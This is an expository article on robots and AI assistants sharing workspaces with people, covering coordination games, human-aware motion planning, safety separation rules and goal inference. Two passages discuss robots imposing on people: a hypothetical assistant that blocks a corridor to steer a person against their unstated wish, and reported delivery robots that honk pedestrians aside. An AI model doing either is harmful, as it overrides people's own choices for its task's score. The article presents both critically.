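# AI assistants that share a workspace with people and can get in their way

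## What it means to share a workspace with an assistant

Some assistants work in the same space as the person they help. Examples include a household robot that clears the table while its owner cooks and a computer-controlled cook that plays beside a person in a video game. The person the assistant should help is its *user*, and anyone else in the room is a *bystander*. Because everyone there moves around and picks things up, the assistant can get in the way as well as help.

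Two cooks in a narrow kitchen illustrate most of what can go wrong in a shared workspace. They collide when one turns around just as the other steps back from the stove. One stops in the aisle to read the recipe and blocks the other, who is carrying a hot pan. There is only one ladle, so one cook has to wait while the other uses it. One cook ruins a soup by salting it when it already had salt in it. After half an hour, one cook may start walking around through the dining room to avoid the other, or give up on the stove and wash dishes instead.

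An assistant in the first cook's place can obstruct or redirect the person it works with. An *obstruction* is an action by the assistant that makes what the person was about to do impossible, slower or harder, such as standing in the aisle or taking the ladle. A *redirection* is a change in the person's route, role or goal caused by the assistant's behaviour, such as the walk through the dining room or the switch to washing up. The two often occur together, because a blocked aisle is a common reason for a detour. But an assistant can also redirect someone without obstructing them. If it picks up the ladle before the person has thought of doing so, it doesn't interfere with anything they were about to do, but it still determines who will serve the soup.

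Robot engineers have made similar lists from the robot's side. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, sorts the conflicts that people cause into four types: an object the robot needs is missing, a person wants to interact with the robot mid-task, a person's activity occupies a place or thing the robot needs, or something has changed state, such as a container that is now full or a path that is now blocked. A robot can cause all four types of conflict for a person. For example, it can interrupt a cook who is counting spoonfuls by asking a question. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes a test in which a person stands in a doorway or is using a device that the robot needs. The robot may ask, propose who goes first or try to persuade the person, and must then finish its task once the way is free. It fails if it forces its way through, takes the object out of the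 person's hand or waits forever.

### The game with a shared reward

To compare assistants, researchers usually describe the situation as a game for two players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version. In a cooking game, each *state* records where both players stand, what they hold and how far along the soup is. At every step each player picks an *action*, such as moving one square, picking something up or standing still. A *transition* rule takes the current state and the two actions and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. In the simulated kitchens of *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), both players move at once, and they stay where they are if they try to enter the same square or pass through each other. A *collision* in such a game uses up a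 step but hurts nobody. Both players receive the same *reward*, a number attached to what happens, such as 20 points for a delivered soup.

The shared reward removes any conflict of interest on paper. An assistant that blocks the cook loses exactly as much as the cook does, so inside the game every obstruction is a failure of coordination. (Research on hidden goals keeps the shared reward and lets only the person know what it is.)

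A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. People do not carry such a rule around with them, but one can still describe what a person tends to do in that form. Write H for the person's policy and A for the assistant's. The *expected joint return* is the total reward that the pair collects on average:

J(H, A) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, xₜ and yₜ are the actions of the person and the assistant, r is the reward, and E is the average over chance events and any randomness in the two policies. The sum runs to the end of the game.

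J has two arguments, so an assistant can be scored only with a partner. The *best response* to H is the policy A that maximises J(H, A). If the assistant may meet several kinds of people, the best response to the mix maximises the average J, weighted by how often each kind turns up. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that such a policy may score lower with a given partner than a policy built for that partner alone, because it has to find out whom it is working with.

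Nobody can write down H for a real person, so developers use a *human model*, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do, or they leave people out altogether. In *self-play*, they pair the agent with copies of itself and train it to raise J(A, A). In *cross-play*, they pair two agents that trained separately and measure how well they work together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) recommends cross-play as an easier substitute for testing with human players. Cross-play is a useful check, but two agents trained by the same method may well share habits that no person has.

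### A corridor in the shape of a ring

For example, a person and an assistant might share a kitchen whose only corridor runs in a ring around a central counter. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes a kitchen of this shape in its cooking game, which a lot of later research builds on. Suppose the task takes 10 steps if the person and the assistant go the same way round, and 18 if they meet head-on and one has to back out. The reward is minus one per step, so fewer steps mean a higher return. The person is equally likely to go clockwise or anticlockwise.

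An assistant that always goes clockwise needs 10 steps half the time and 18 the other half, an average of 14. One that waits one step to see which way the person goes and then follows always needs 1 + 10 = 11 steps.

Sometimes the assistant should commit at once instead of waiting. If p is the chance that the person goes the same way as the assistant, committing at once takes 10p + 18(1 − p) = 18 − 8p steps on average, which is fewer than the 11 steps needed when it waits only if p is greater than 7/8. A head-on meeting wastes eight steps and a look wastes one, so looking is worthwhile unless the chance of guessing wrong is under one in eight. With a colleague who has gone clockwise 95 times out of 100, committing takes 10.4 steps on average, so the assistant should commit, but with a stranger it should wait. The right move differs only because the assistant's belief about the person differs.

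The person's first step may also mislead the assistant. If that step shows the true direction only nine times in ten, an assistant that waits and follows it averages 11.8 steps, and committing is better than waiting once p exceeds 0.775.

The table gives the number of steps for each pairing of three policies.

| | Always clockwise | Always anticlockwise | Wait, watch, follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always clockwise** | 10 | 18 | 11 |
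| **Always anticlockwise** | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| **Wait, watch, follow** | 11 | 11 | never finish |

Of the three policies, waiting is the best response to a person who may go either way. A developer who looked only at the self-play results, which are on the diagonal, would reject it because two copies of it wait for each other forever. The developer would instead choose one of the fixed directions, which work perfectly with their own copies. Cross-play between two separately trained agents that had settled on opposite directions would reveal the problem, because they would take 18 steps together, compared with 10 for each agent paired with its own copy.

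*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a *convention* as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right. Going clockwise is also a convention. Two habits count as different conventions only if the score falls when partners are swapped. Sarkar and colleagues note that two cooks can take different routes to the same pot without bothering each other, in which case either can work with the other's usual partner. Conventions that do lower the score after a swap can arise in training. Zhang and colleagues examined separately trained agents in the ring kitchen, each holding an onion in the same corner, and found that some preferred the move that starts a clockwise trip while others preferred the move that starts an anticlockwise one.

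People also follow conventions, so a chance of one half is often the wrong starting estimate. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a hallway 1.85 metres wide, where people expect to pass each other by moving to the right. The robot always turned left 2.75 metres from the person, too late for them to change course. The experimenters arranged this conflict to find out whether people would understand the robot's turn signals, but the participants could not make sense of them.

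Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of agent on nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairing each agent with another of its own kind. Agents that ignored the other cook and took whichever job they could finish soonest needed 71 steps on average and made 17 "shuffles", moves that undo the previous move, as when two people in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. Agents that kept a probability for each possible division of the work, and updated it by Bayes' rule after every action they saw, needed 35 steps and made one shuffle. Tracking the division of work explains only part of this gap, because the first kind of agent also couldn't plan jobs that require two cooks.

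The intermediate comparisons are more informative. An agent that had the same sensible starting beliefs but never revised them needed 38 steps, while one that revised its beliefs but started with no preference among the possible divisions needed 50. In these kitchens, a good first guess apparently saved more steps than updating did, but without updating, the shuffles rose from 1.0 to 2.6. All the partners were programs, and people may be harder to predict.

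Standing still can also cause problems, which the ring example leaves out, because the person is also trying to work out what the assistant will do. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places such as airports, describes a robot that stopped in some pedestrians' path when it would probably have been clear of them had it kept going. They could not tell whether to wait or go. They parted and walked round it on both sides, and then the robot started moving again, into the new path of a mother and child.

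### What the shared score leaves out

In the ring example, the assistant could also block the person instead of waiting or guessing. It steps into the anticlockwise branch just long enough for the person to see that the way is shut, which takes no extra time. The person goes clockwise and the task takes 10 steps, one fewer than with the assistant that waits and follows, so the blocking assistant is better by the shared score. A person with no preference loses nothing, but one who wanted to go anticlockwise, past the window, to check on a child in the garden does, and J is the same in both cases. A designer could add the preference to the reward only if they knew what it was.

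Redirecting people can also help them. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a new chef who joins a kitchen and sees that the cooks would do better if they divided the jobs differently. An assistant trained only to follow will never try such a change, however poor the existing arrangement, even though some conventions score much higher than others. But the score is the same whether the cooks welcomed the change or only put up with it.

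Finer measures of time help a little. *Human idle time* is the time a person spends waiting because of the assistant, but experimenters often measure something broader. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022), for example, counts all the time in which the person performs no action, whatever the reason. In *MAD-TN*, Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel (2019) propose a narrower measure, resource delay, which is the time between when someone is ready to use a thing and when it becomes available, such as the time the cook spends waiting for the ladle.

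Neither measure shows whether the person minded. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested such measures by having people watch a simulated team. They rated the teamwork as smoother when the human had more idle time, and Hoffman guessed that they saw this time as a chance to rest. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real robot and a real person. Idle time made no difference to seven of their eight ratings, and there was weak evidence that shorter resource delays improved one rating. The judges in both studies were spectators, and someone who had to wait for the robot might answer differently.

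Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, asked 56 people to judge robots they were trying to get past. In a game, participants had to leave a hotel during a fire alarm, down a corridor 2.2 metres wide with four robots in it. The robots took the shortest path down the middle, froze, moved along the wall towards the exit, or pulled aside, into niches where the corridor had them. Participants ranked pulling aside first and the shortest path last, and the differences in rank were large. They also rated the shortest-path robots the most obstructive and the most selfish.

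When the robots moved along the wall, participants in the corridor with niches reported more delay than participants in the corridor without them, although their recorded movements did not differ significantly. Zhou and colleagues think people expected the robots to use the niches and felt delayed when the robots did not. The effect is weak and comes from two separate groups of 28, mostly young people at universities, so it is at most suggestive. Still, a score based on steps and seconds could not have measured it. Zhang and colleagues also asked their players about frustration and interference, in addition to recording the score.

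Bystanders fare even worse, because the game has two players and a third person appears only as part of the state, like a counter. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots on pavements, reports that pedestrians typically step aside, slow down or change direction while the robot holds its course. The study calls the expectation that people will make way "robot privilege". The robots honk or play a recorded voice asking people to let them pass. None of this makes the delivery take longer, so a score for the delivery would not reflect it. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a phone, but made a silent detour when it met a barking dog.

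## Robots that keep clear of people, 2006–2015

The first planners that roboticists designed with people in mind made the robot do all the avoiding, whereas delivery robots that hold their course leave pedestrians to avoid a collision. These planners used sensor readings of the person's position, or predictions of where the person's arm would go next, to find a way for the robot to do its job at a comfortable distance, but they had no information about what the person wanted to get done.

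### Adding up the cost of a path

An ordinary path planner divides the floor into small squares, closes off any that contain walls or furniture, and searches for the shortest route through the rest. It treats a person as another closed square, so the robot may pass a hand's width behind someone's back if that route is the shortest. From 2006, Sisbot, Alami and colleagues in Toulouse changed what the planner minimises. In *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007), they argue that a path should be socially acceptable and easy for people to understand as well as safe. Their planner takes into account what the person can see and where they prefer a robot to be.

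In planners of this kind, each open square carries up to three extra costs. The distance cost is highest next to the person and falls to nothing a few metres away. The visibility cost is high wherever the person would have to turn round to see the robot, so a square behind them costs more than one equally far in front. The surprise cost applies to squares that a wall or cupboard hides from the person, and it is highest where the robot would emerge right beside them. The planner adds these costs to the length of the path:

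C(path) = Σ [ ℓ(c) + w₁D(c) + w₂V(c) + w₃S(c) ]

The sum runs over the squares c on the path, and ℓ is the length of the step into each square. D, V and S are the penalties for distance, visibility and surprise, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how many metres of detour each penalty equals. A standard search program finds the path with the lowest total and searches again when the person moves.

Suppose a cook stands at the stove with their back to the room, and a robot has to get from the sink to the door. With invented numbers, the three possible routes might compare like this:

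| Route | Length | Distance cost | Visibility cost | Surprise cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the cook's back | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Through the pantry, coming out beside the cook | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Round the far side of the table | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A planner that considers only length sends the robot behind the cook. With the extra penalties, it sends the robot round the table. If the designer halves all three weights, the totals become 7, 8 and 7.5, and the robot goes behind the cook again. How the robot behaves around people therefore depends on the weights the designer chooses.

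The method also has no way to represent an obstruction. If the plates are on the far side of the table and the cook is about to fetch them, the "considerate" route takes the robot where the cook is going, and the total is still 8. The visibility cost may make this more likely, because people tend to face the way they are about to walk.

### Predicting where an arm will be

At a workbench, the robot and the person are too close for a wide detour, so the robot needs to predict where the person's arm will be in the next second. In 2013, Mainprice and Berenson published a planner that compared the start of a reach with reaches it had learned earlier, and worked out the space the arm would probably sweep through. It then looked for a robot movement that entered this space as little as possible, and kept revising the plan while the robot moved.

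The quality of such a plan depends on the prediction. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, describe a more general way to learn one. They assume that a person reaches in a way that minimises some cost function, and that this function can be worked out from recorded movements. This is called *inverse optimal control* because ordinary optimal control starts with a cost function and finds the best movement.

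The researchers used motion capture to record pairs of people doing an assembly task together, and cut the recordings by hand into single reaches. Each reach lasts about a second and is represented as 100 postures, each with 23 numbers for the joints. The researchers then chose features that might matter to a person reaching, such as how smooth the movement is and how close it comes to the other person. The cost of a reach ξ is a weighted sum of these features, C(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ), and the program has to find the weights w.

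To find them, it generates many alternatives to each recorded reach. These are also smooth, and the program throws out any that hit an obstacle or the other person. It then picks the weights that minimise

−Σᵢ log [ exp(−w·Φᵢ) / Σₛ exp(−w·Φᵢₛ) ]

where Φᵢ holds the features of recorded reach i and Φᵢₛ those of its alternative s. The expression is small when the real reaches are cheap compared with what the person could have done instead. If people regularly take a longer way round to keep clear of a colleague's elbow, for example, the weight on closeness has to be large, or else the shorter reaches would come out cheaper.

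The program predicts a new reach by finding the best-scoring movement from the person's current posture to the target region. It assumes the coworker is standing still, advances the prediction by a fraction of a second, and plans again from the new positions. Mainprice and colleagues found that this method predicted reaches better than the baseline methods in most cases, including when the coworker was a robot. Replanning at each step gave better predictions than planning once when the two people's movements interfered a lot.

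The method works for one-armed reaches in a known task, which covers plenty of factory work but little kitchen work. Re-planning is an advantage, but it also creates a difficulty for any robot that uses the prediction. People change their reach in response to whoever is next to them, so where the arm goes depends partly on what the robot does. A planner that predicts the arm's path first and then moves the robot out of the way ignores the robot's effect on that path.

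### A test with people at the same table

In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) tested whether people benefit when a robot arm keeps out of their way. Participants placed screws in a table while the arm moved from screw to screw to simulate applying sealant. Each participant worked with both a standard version of the robot, which took the shortest path to its next position, and a human-aware version, which planned its movements around the person.

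With the human-aware robot, participants finished the task 5.57% faster, and the person and the robot moved at the same time 19.9% more. The average distance between them was 15.1% greater. The person's idle time fell by 2.96% and the robot's by 17.3%. In questionnaires, participants said they felt safer and more comfortable with the human-aware robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

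The result matters because keeping the robot further from the person could have slowed the work down. The time saved was modest, at less than seven seconds on a two-minute job, and most of the reduction in waiting was the robot's rather than the person's. The satisfaction ratings are perhaps the stronger finding, since they came from people who had worked beside the robot, unlike the spectators in the studies by Hoffman and by Weiss and colleagues. But the ratings cannot show whether people liked the extra distance, the smoother work or both. The standard robot was also easy to improve on, because its path took no account of the person.

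### When every path looks unsafe

A robot that plans only safe paths can end up standing still in a crowd, where there may be no clear space to move into. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, getting in the way of the people it was meant to avoid.

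One explanation is uncertainty about where people will go. A planner can predict fairly well where a pedestrian will be in half a second, but in three seconds the pedestrian could be almost anywhere within a few metres. If the robot has to avoid every place where each person might be, these areas grow the further ahead it plans, until they join up and block every path. On this view, better predictions would solve the problem.

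Trautman and Krause disagree. They argue that a robot freezes because its planner treats people's paths as fixed before the robot has chosen its own, and that the quality and uncertainty of the individual predictions have little to do with it. If several people walk towards the robot side by side and fill a corridor, a perfect forecast of where they would walk if the robot were not there contains no gap, so a planner that relies on it finds no way through. When a person approaches such a group, a gap usually opens because people in the group see someone coming and move over. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robot navigation among people before 2010 predicted first and acted afterwards.

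The remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. For each person, a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* gives a range of possible paths, each with a probability. The robot gets a range of possible paths too. Trautman and Krause multiply these separate predictions by a factor ψ, which is close to zero for any combination in which two paths come too near each other at the same moment:

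p(r, h₁, …, hₙ) ∝ ψ(r, h₁, …, hₙ) · p(r) · p(h₁) · … · p(hₙ)

Here r is the robot's path and h₁ to hₙ are the paths of the n people. The planner searches for the most probable combination of these paths, and the robot follows its own path from that combination.

As a simplified case, suppose a person is coming down a narrow corridor and, judging by past behaviour, will stay in the middle with probability 0.8 or move to either side with probability 0.1 each. The robot can pass only if the person moves to the opposite side. If the person's movement is predicted separately from the robot's, each side has only a 10% chance of being clear, so the robot stops. Now multiply each probability by ψ, which is 1 if the two take opposite sides, 0.01 if the person stays in the middle, and 0 if both take the same side. If the robot goes right, the person's three options have weights of 0.1 × 1, 0.8 × 0.01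 and 0. The chance that the person makes room is then 0.1/0.108, or about 93%, so the robot goes ahead.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction in 488 runs with a real robot among people. They had extended the model so that each person could be heading for one of several goals. The journal article, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as this extended version. This is good evidence that people in a crowd make way for a robot and that a planner can rely on this.

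But the jump from 10% to 93% came entirely from ψ, the assumption that people will cooperate. Someone looking at a phone or pushing a pram may still stay in the middle. When the method does work, it is often because a person has changed their route for the robot. With joint prediction, then, the robot obstructs people less but redirects some of them instead. A few years later, researchers began to design robots that influence people on purpose.

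### Slowing down and stopping by rule

Factories can't rely on people to make way for an industrial arm that could break their bones. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out four ways for a person and a robot to work together: the robot stops while the person is in its workspace, the person guides it by hand, the robot keeps a safe distance, or it limits its force so that contact does no injury. Keeping a safe distance is called *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors track how far away the person is, and the robot slows down or stops before they come closer than the *protective separation distance*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula:

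Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

- Sₕ is how far the person could move before the robot has come to a stop.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is how far it moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

If nothing measures the person's speed, the engineer has to assume the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person could cover 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.16 metres for the last three terms gives a separation distance of 1.05 metres. If the robot moves at half the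 speed and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.65 metres, so a robot can keep working near a person if it slows down.

In both cases, the distance the person is assumed to walk makes up more than half of the total. Someone who stands at a bench with their back to the robot gets the same margin as someone who walks straight at it. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the monitored area in a factory often reaches into the walkways, so a person passing by can slow the robot down. A driverless cart can also slow it down, because ordinary sensors cannot tell a cart from a person. They propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart, so that the robot can work at full speed closer to a cart.

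The rule is still in force. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, and moved the specification's requirements for shared workspaces into the standard's second part.

In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) used a camera and image-recognition software to locate a person's body parts beside a robot arm that was driving screws. When a body part came too close, the arm slowed, without stopping, to a speed at which hitting that part would not injure the person. The work cycle was up to 15% shorter than with conventional safety equipment. That figure is the best result from one task with few participants, and the system has no safety certificate, so it shows how much time a coarse version of the rule can add, not how much every factory loses. Allowing gentle contact can also keep a robot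 from freezing. Crowe (2021), in *Researchers develop human-aware motion planning algorithm*, describes work at MIT that counts a movement as safe if any impact would be harmless, which leaves the robot more paths to choose from.

A robot can also save time by planning for the rule. In *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), the planner estimates how much the robot would have to slow down near the person and picks the path it expects to be fastest, even if that path is longer. Ten participants worked beside a robot that moved objects between boxes, once with this planner and once with one that took the shortest path. With this planner, the robot moved 16 objects in 135 seconds instead of 166, and its average distance from the person rose from 0.96 to 1.07 metres. The participants' work took 109 seconds instead of 115. As in Lasota and Shah's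 study, keeping clear helped both the person and the robot, but the robot gained more.

Stopping can even defeat the purpose of the rule. *SplatCtrl* (2026) includes a pilot study in which eight people moved and rebuilt a stack of cubes next to a robot arm doing its own task. One version of the arm kept moving and steered around the person. The other stopped whenever the person entered its workspace and could not move out of the way until they left. It often stopped close to where the person was working, leaving less space between them than the version that kept moving.

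## Robots that infer a person's goal and work on another, 2007–2018

A robot that only keeps clear of people's bodies can still get in the way of their work. Starting in 2007, researchers built robots that also predict a person's next step in the task. Such a robot can get the right tool ready or start a job the person is not about to do. If the prediction is wrong, the robot may bring the wrong tool or reach for the thing the person wants.

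### Getting the tool ready

Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, tested this idea in a simulated factory where a person and a robot build carts at a shared workbench. The person brings the parts, and the robot fetches a welder, a rivet gun or one of two wrenches and joins the parts.

A reactive robot waits until there are two parts on the bench and then fetches the tool they need. The anticipatory robot counts how often each situation has led to a need for each tool. It then compares the expected times of fetching a tool, putting one back, swapping tools and waiting, including the time to correct a mistake if the person brings a different part. When a simulated person always brought the cart's body after its floor, the robot began fetching the welder early on the fifth trial. When the person did this only 70% of the time, the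 robot kept waiting for 12 trials.

Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people to build ten carts each with either an anticipatory or a reactive robot, and analysed the building times of 27. People's best times were significantly shorter with the anticipatory robot, but their average times were not. The person and the robot were both moving 32% of the time with the anticipatory robot and 23% with the reactive one, while the person's idle time was about the same. Participants rated the anticipatory robot's commitment to the team's success at 5.0 out of 7 and the reactive robot's at 2.8.

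Anticipation made the robot seem a better teammate without clearly speeding up the work. Hoffman and Breazeal think ten carts were too few, partly because some participants noticed the robot's behaviour had changed and tried different building orders to work out what it was doing, which made them harder to predict. *Anticipatory Perceptual Simulation for Human-Robot Joint Practice*, a follow-up by the same pair, did find a significant gain in efficiency, but people who worked with the anticipatory robot also blamed themselves more.

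### Swapping roles and showing intent

Counting a person's actions can't show what they want the robot to do. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) borrowed cross-training from human teams, whose members sometimes practise each other's jobs. In their task, the person places three screws and the robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws first, and others want each one drilled straight away.

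The person and the robot practise in a virtual workshop, alternating between two phases. In the first, the person places and the robot drills, while the program updates its probabilities for what the person will do next. In the second, they swap roles, and the program raises the reward for each drilling action in the situation where the person chose it. The program then works out a new policy from the updated probabilities and rewards, and the two phases repeat.

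Thirty-six people took part. Some practised by swapping roles with the robot, while the others watched it drill and marked each of its actions good, neutral or bad. The experimenters always started the robot with a policy that clashed with the participant's stated preference. After practice, an average of 96% of the robot's drilling actions matched what the participant wanted in the role-swapping group, compared with 75% in the other group. The role-swapping group also trusted the robot more.

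Everyone then did the task with a real robot arm. Nikolaidis and Shah compared waiting times among the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Those who had swapped roles waited 7.19 seconds on average, and the others waited 10.17. (The paper reports this as a 41% decrease, but it is 29%.) Those who had swapped roles also spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot. The study shows that swapping roles works better than giving marks. But participants had already described their preferred order in words, and nobody tested whether telling the robot that order would have worked as well.

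Some of the waiting happened because participants did not know what the robot would do next. A robot can make its next action clearer by how it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish *predictable* motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out early. If a robot reaches straight for the right-hand jar of two that stand close together, its motion is predictable, but for most of the way it could be heading for either jar. A reach that swings out to the right is less predictable but shows the goal sooner.

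In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating a robot's motion helps people infer its goal only up to a point. Motion that strays too far from what people expect confuses them and makes them less sure of the goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with a robot and found that legible motion led to smoother teamwork than predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal without collisions could slow the task and lower people's opinion of the collaboration.

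### Acting before the goal is certain

The robot also has to infer the person's goal from their movements. Most earlier systems used a *predict-then-act* approach, waiting until one goal was probable enough and then planning for that goal alone. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell argued that a robot can often help sooner, because some actions are useful whichever goal the person has. They first applied this idea to helping a person steer a robot arm with a joystick. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues extended it to a person and a robot doing separate jobs at the same table.

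The robot keeps a *belief*, which is a probability b(g) for each goal g that the person might have. To update it, the program assumes that people usually move efficiently towards their goal. Let V_g(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal g from position x, and Q_g(x, u) the cost if the person first makes movement u and then continues as well as possible. The difference between them is the effort that u wastes if g is the goal. The more a movement would waste, the less probable it is:

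p(u | x, g) = exp( V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u) )

After each movement, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by this number and rescales the results so they add up to one.

For example, suppose that every 10 centimetres of hand movement counts as 1 unit, and that there is one box to the left and one to the right, each with a belief of 0.5. The hand moves 10 centimetres straight towards the left box. If that box is the goal, the movement wastes nothing and its factor is 1. If the right box is the goal, the hand has moved 1 unit and is now 1 unit further away, so the movement wastes 2 units and its factor is exp(−2), or 0.135. The belief in the left box rises to 1/1.135, or 0.88. But if both boxes were straight ahead and close together, a forward movement would waste almost nothing for either, and the belief would hardly change. A predict-then-act robot can therefore wait a long time before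 acting at a cluttered table.

The designer also lists the pairs of goals that the person and the robot cannot pursue at once. Call this list R. If they cannot work on the same box, R pairs each box with itself. For every goal g the person might have, the robot finds the cheapest of its own remaining goals that R allows:

W_g(x) = min V_g′(x), over all g′ for which (g, g′) is not in R

Here x stands for the robot's position. The robot then picks the action a with the lowest cost averaged over the belief:

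a = argmin Σ_g b(g) · [ C_g(x, a) + W_g(x′) ]

C_g is the immediate cost of the action if the person's goal is g, and x′ is the position the action leads to. The program repeats the whole calculation 50 times a second, so the robot can change course as soon as the belief changes.

Suppose there are four boxes, A to D, and the person's hand is moving towards the gap between A and B. Both robots estimate a 45% chance that the person wants A, 45% for B, and 5% each for C and D. A predict-then-act robot with a 50% threshold waits, because no box has reached it. The other robot can start at once, because it only needs a box that the person probably doesn't want, such as C or D.

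How well the robot chooses depends on where the boxes are. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, explain that, with the simple distance costs in these experiments, the robot moves in a weighted average of the straight-line directions to the boxes. Each box's weight is the total probability the robot assigns to the human goals for which that box would be the nearest one it is allowed to work on. The table shows the result for two arrangements, one in which C is nearest to the robot, followed by D, and one in which A is nearest, followed by C.

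| Box | Belief that the person wants it | Weight if C is nearest, then D | Weight if A is nearest, then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| **B** | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| **D** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first arrangement, the robot heads for C, which is a good choice. In the second, it leans towards A, even though it estimates a 45% chance that the person is reaching for A and only a 5% chance that they are reaching for C. It does so because A is its nearest permitted box if the person's goal is B, C or D, and the chances of those three goals add up to 55%.

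Bhatt and colleagues found this failure by searching simulated tasks for ones that went badly. In one task, the robot had two boxes left to stamp and was closer to the one the person was reaching for. It assigned a higher total probability to the person's other possible goals than to that box, so it went there too, and then had to go back to the other box. The researchers reproduced the failure with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. They describe such cases as rare, and their study does not estimate how often people would encounter them.

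### Why the robot never acts just to find out

The failure comes from a shortcut. An ideal planner would choose one policy π for the whole uncertain situation, taking into account what the robot might learn along the way. Write V_g^π for the total cost of following π when the person's goal is g. The ideal planner minimises the average of this cost:

min_π Σ_g b(g) V_g^π

This kind of problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, and it is generally too hard to solve exactly for an arm that can move in any direction. *Hindsight optimisation* reverses the order of the two operations:

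Σ_g b(g) min_π V_g^π

The program can now use a different best policy for each goal, as if someone would reveal the goal at the next step. The result is never higher than the true minimum and is often too optimistic.

Hindsight optimisation assumes the person's goal is about to become known, so it gives no value to finding it out sooner. In the ring-shaped corridor, for example, waiting and then following takes 11 steps, while asking the person which way they are going takes two steps and brings the total to 12. The robot therefore waits. This works if the person sets off, but if they are waiting for the robot, it learns nothing, the totals are the same at the next step, and it keeps waiting. A planner that took account of what it could learn would ask.

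Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because a person who is busy with a task reveals information just by moving. With a joystick, gathering more would mean steering the arm to a place where the user's next movement would best distinguish between the goals, and they expect users to find this frustrating. By contrast, *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a robot that rearranges objects and projects virtual obstacles into the workspace before the work starts, so that people take routes that show their goals more clearly. This improves predictions, but it changes how people move, and the paper leaves open whether that makes the work more tiring or confusing.

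Javdani and colleagues also assume that the person has a fixed goal and ignores what the robot does. This assumption is convenient, but it repeats the mistake that Trautman and Krause found in robots that freeze in crowds. If the robot reaches for box C first, a person who was going there may well switch to D. In an *assistance game*, by contrast, the person can act to inform the robot.

### Wrapping gifts with a robot

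Javdani and colleagues tested the method with HERB, a two-armed robot, on a row of four boxes. The participant tied a ribbon round each box, and HERB stamped each one with a marker. HERB's hand got in the way if both worked on the same box. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two who did not follow instructions. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One used hindsight optimisation, one waited until a goal reached a probability of 50% and then committed to a box, and one stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

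| | Hindsight optimisation | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total time** | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| **Robot's working time** | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| **Trials with a collision** | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
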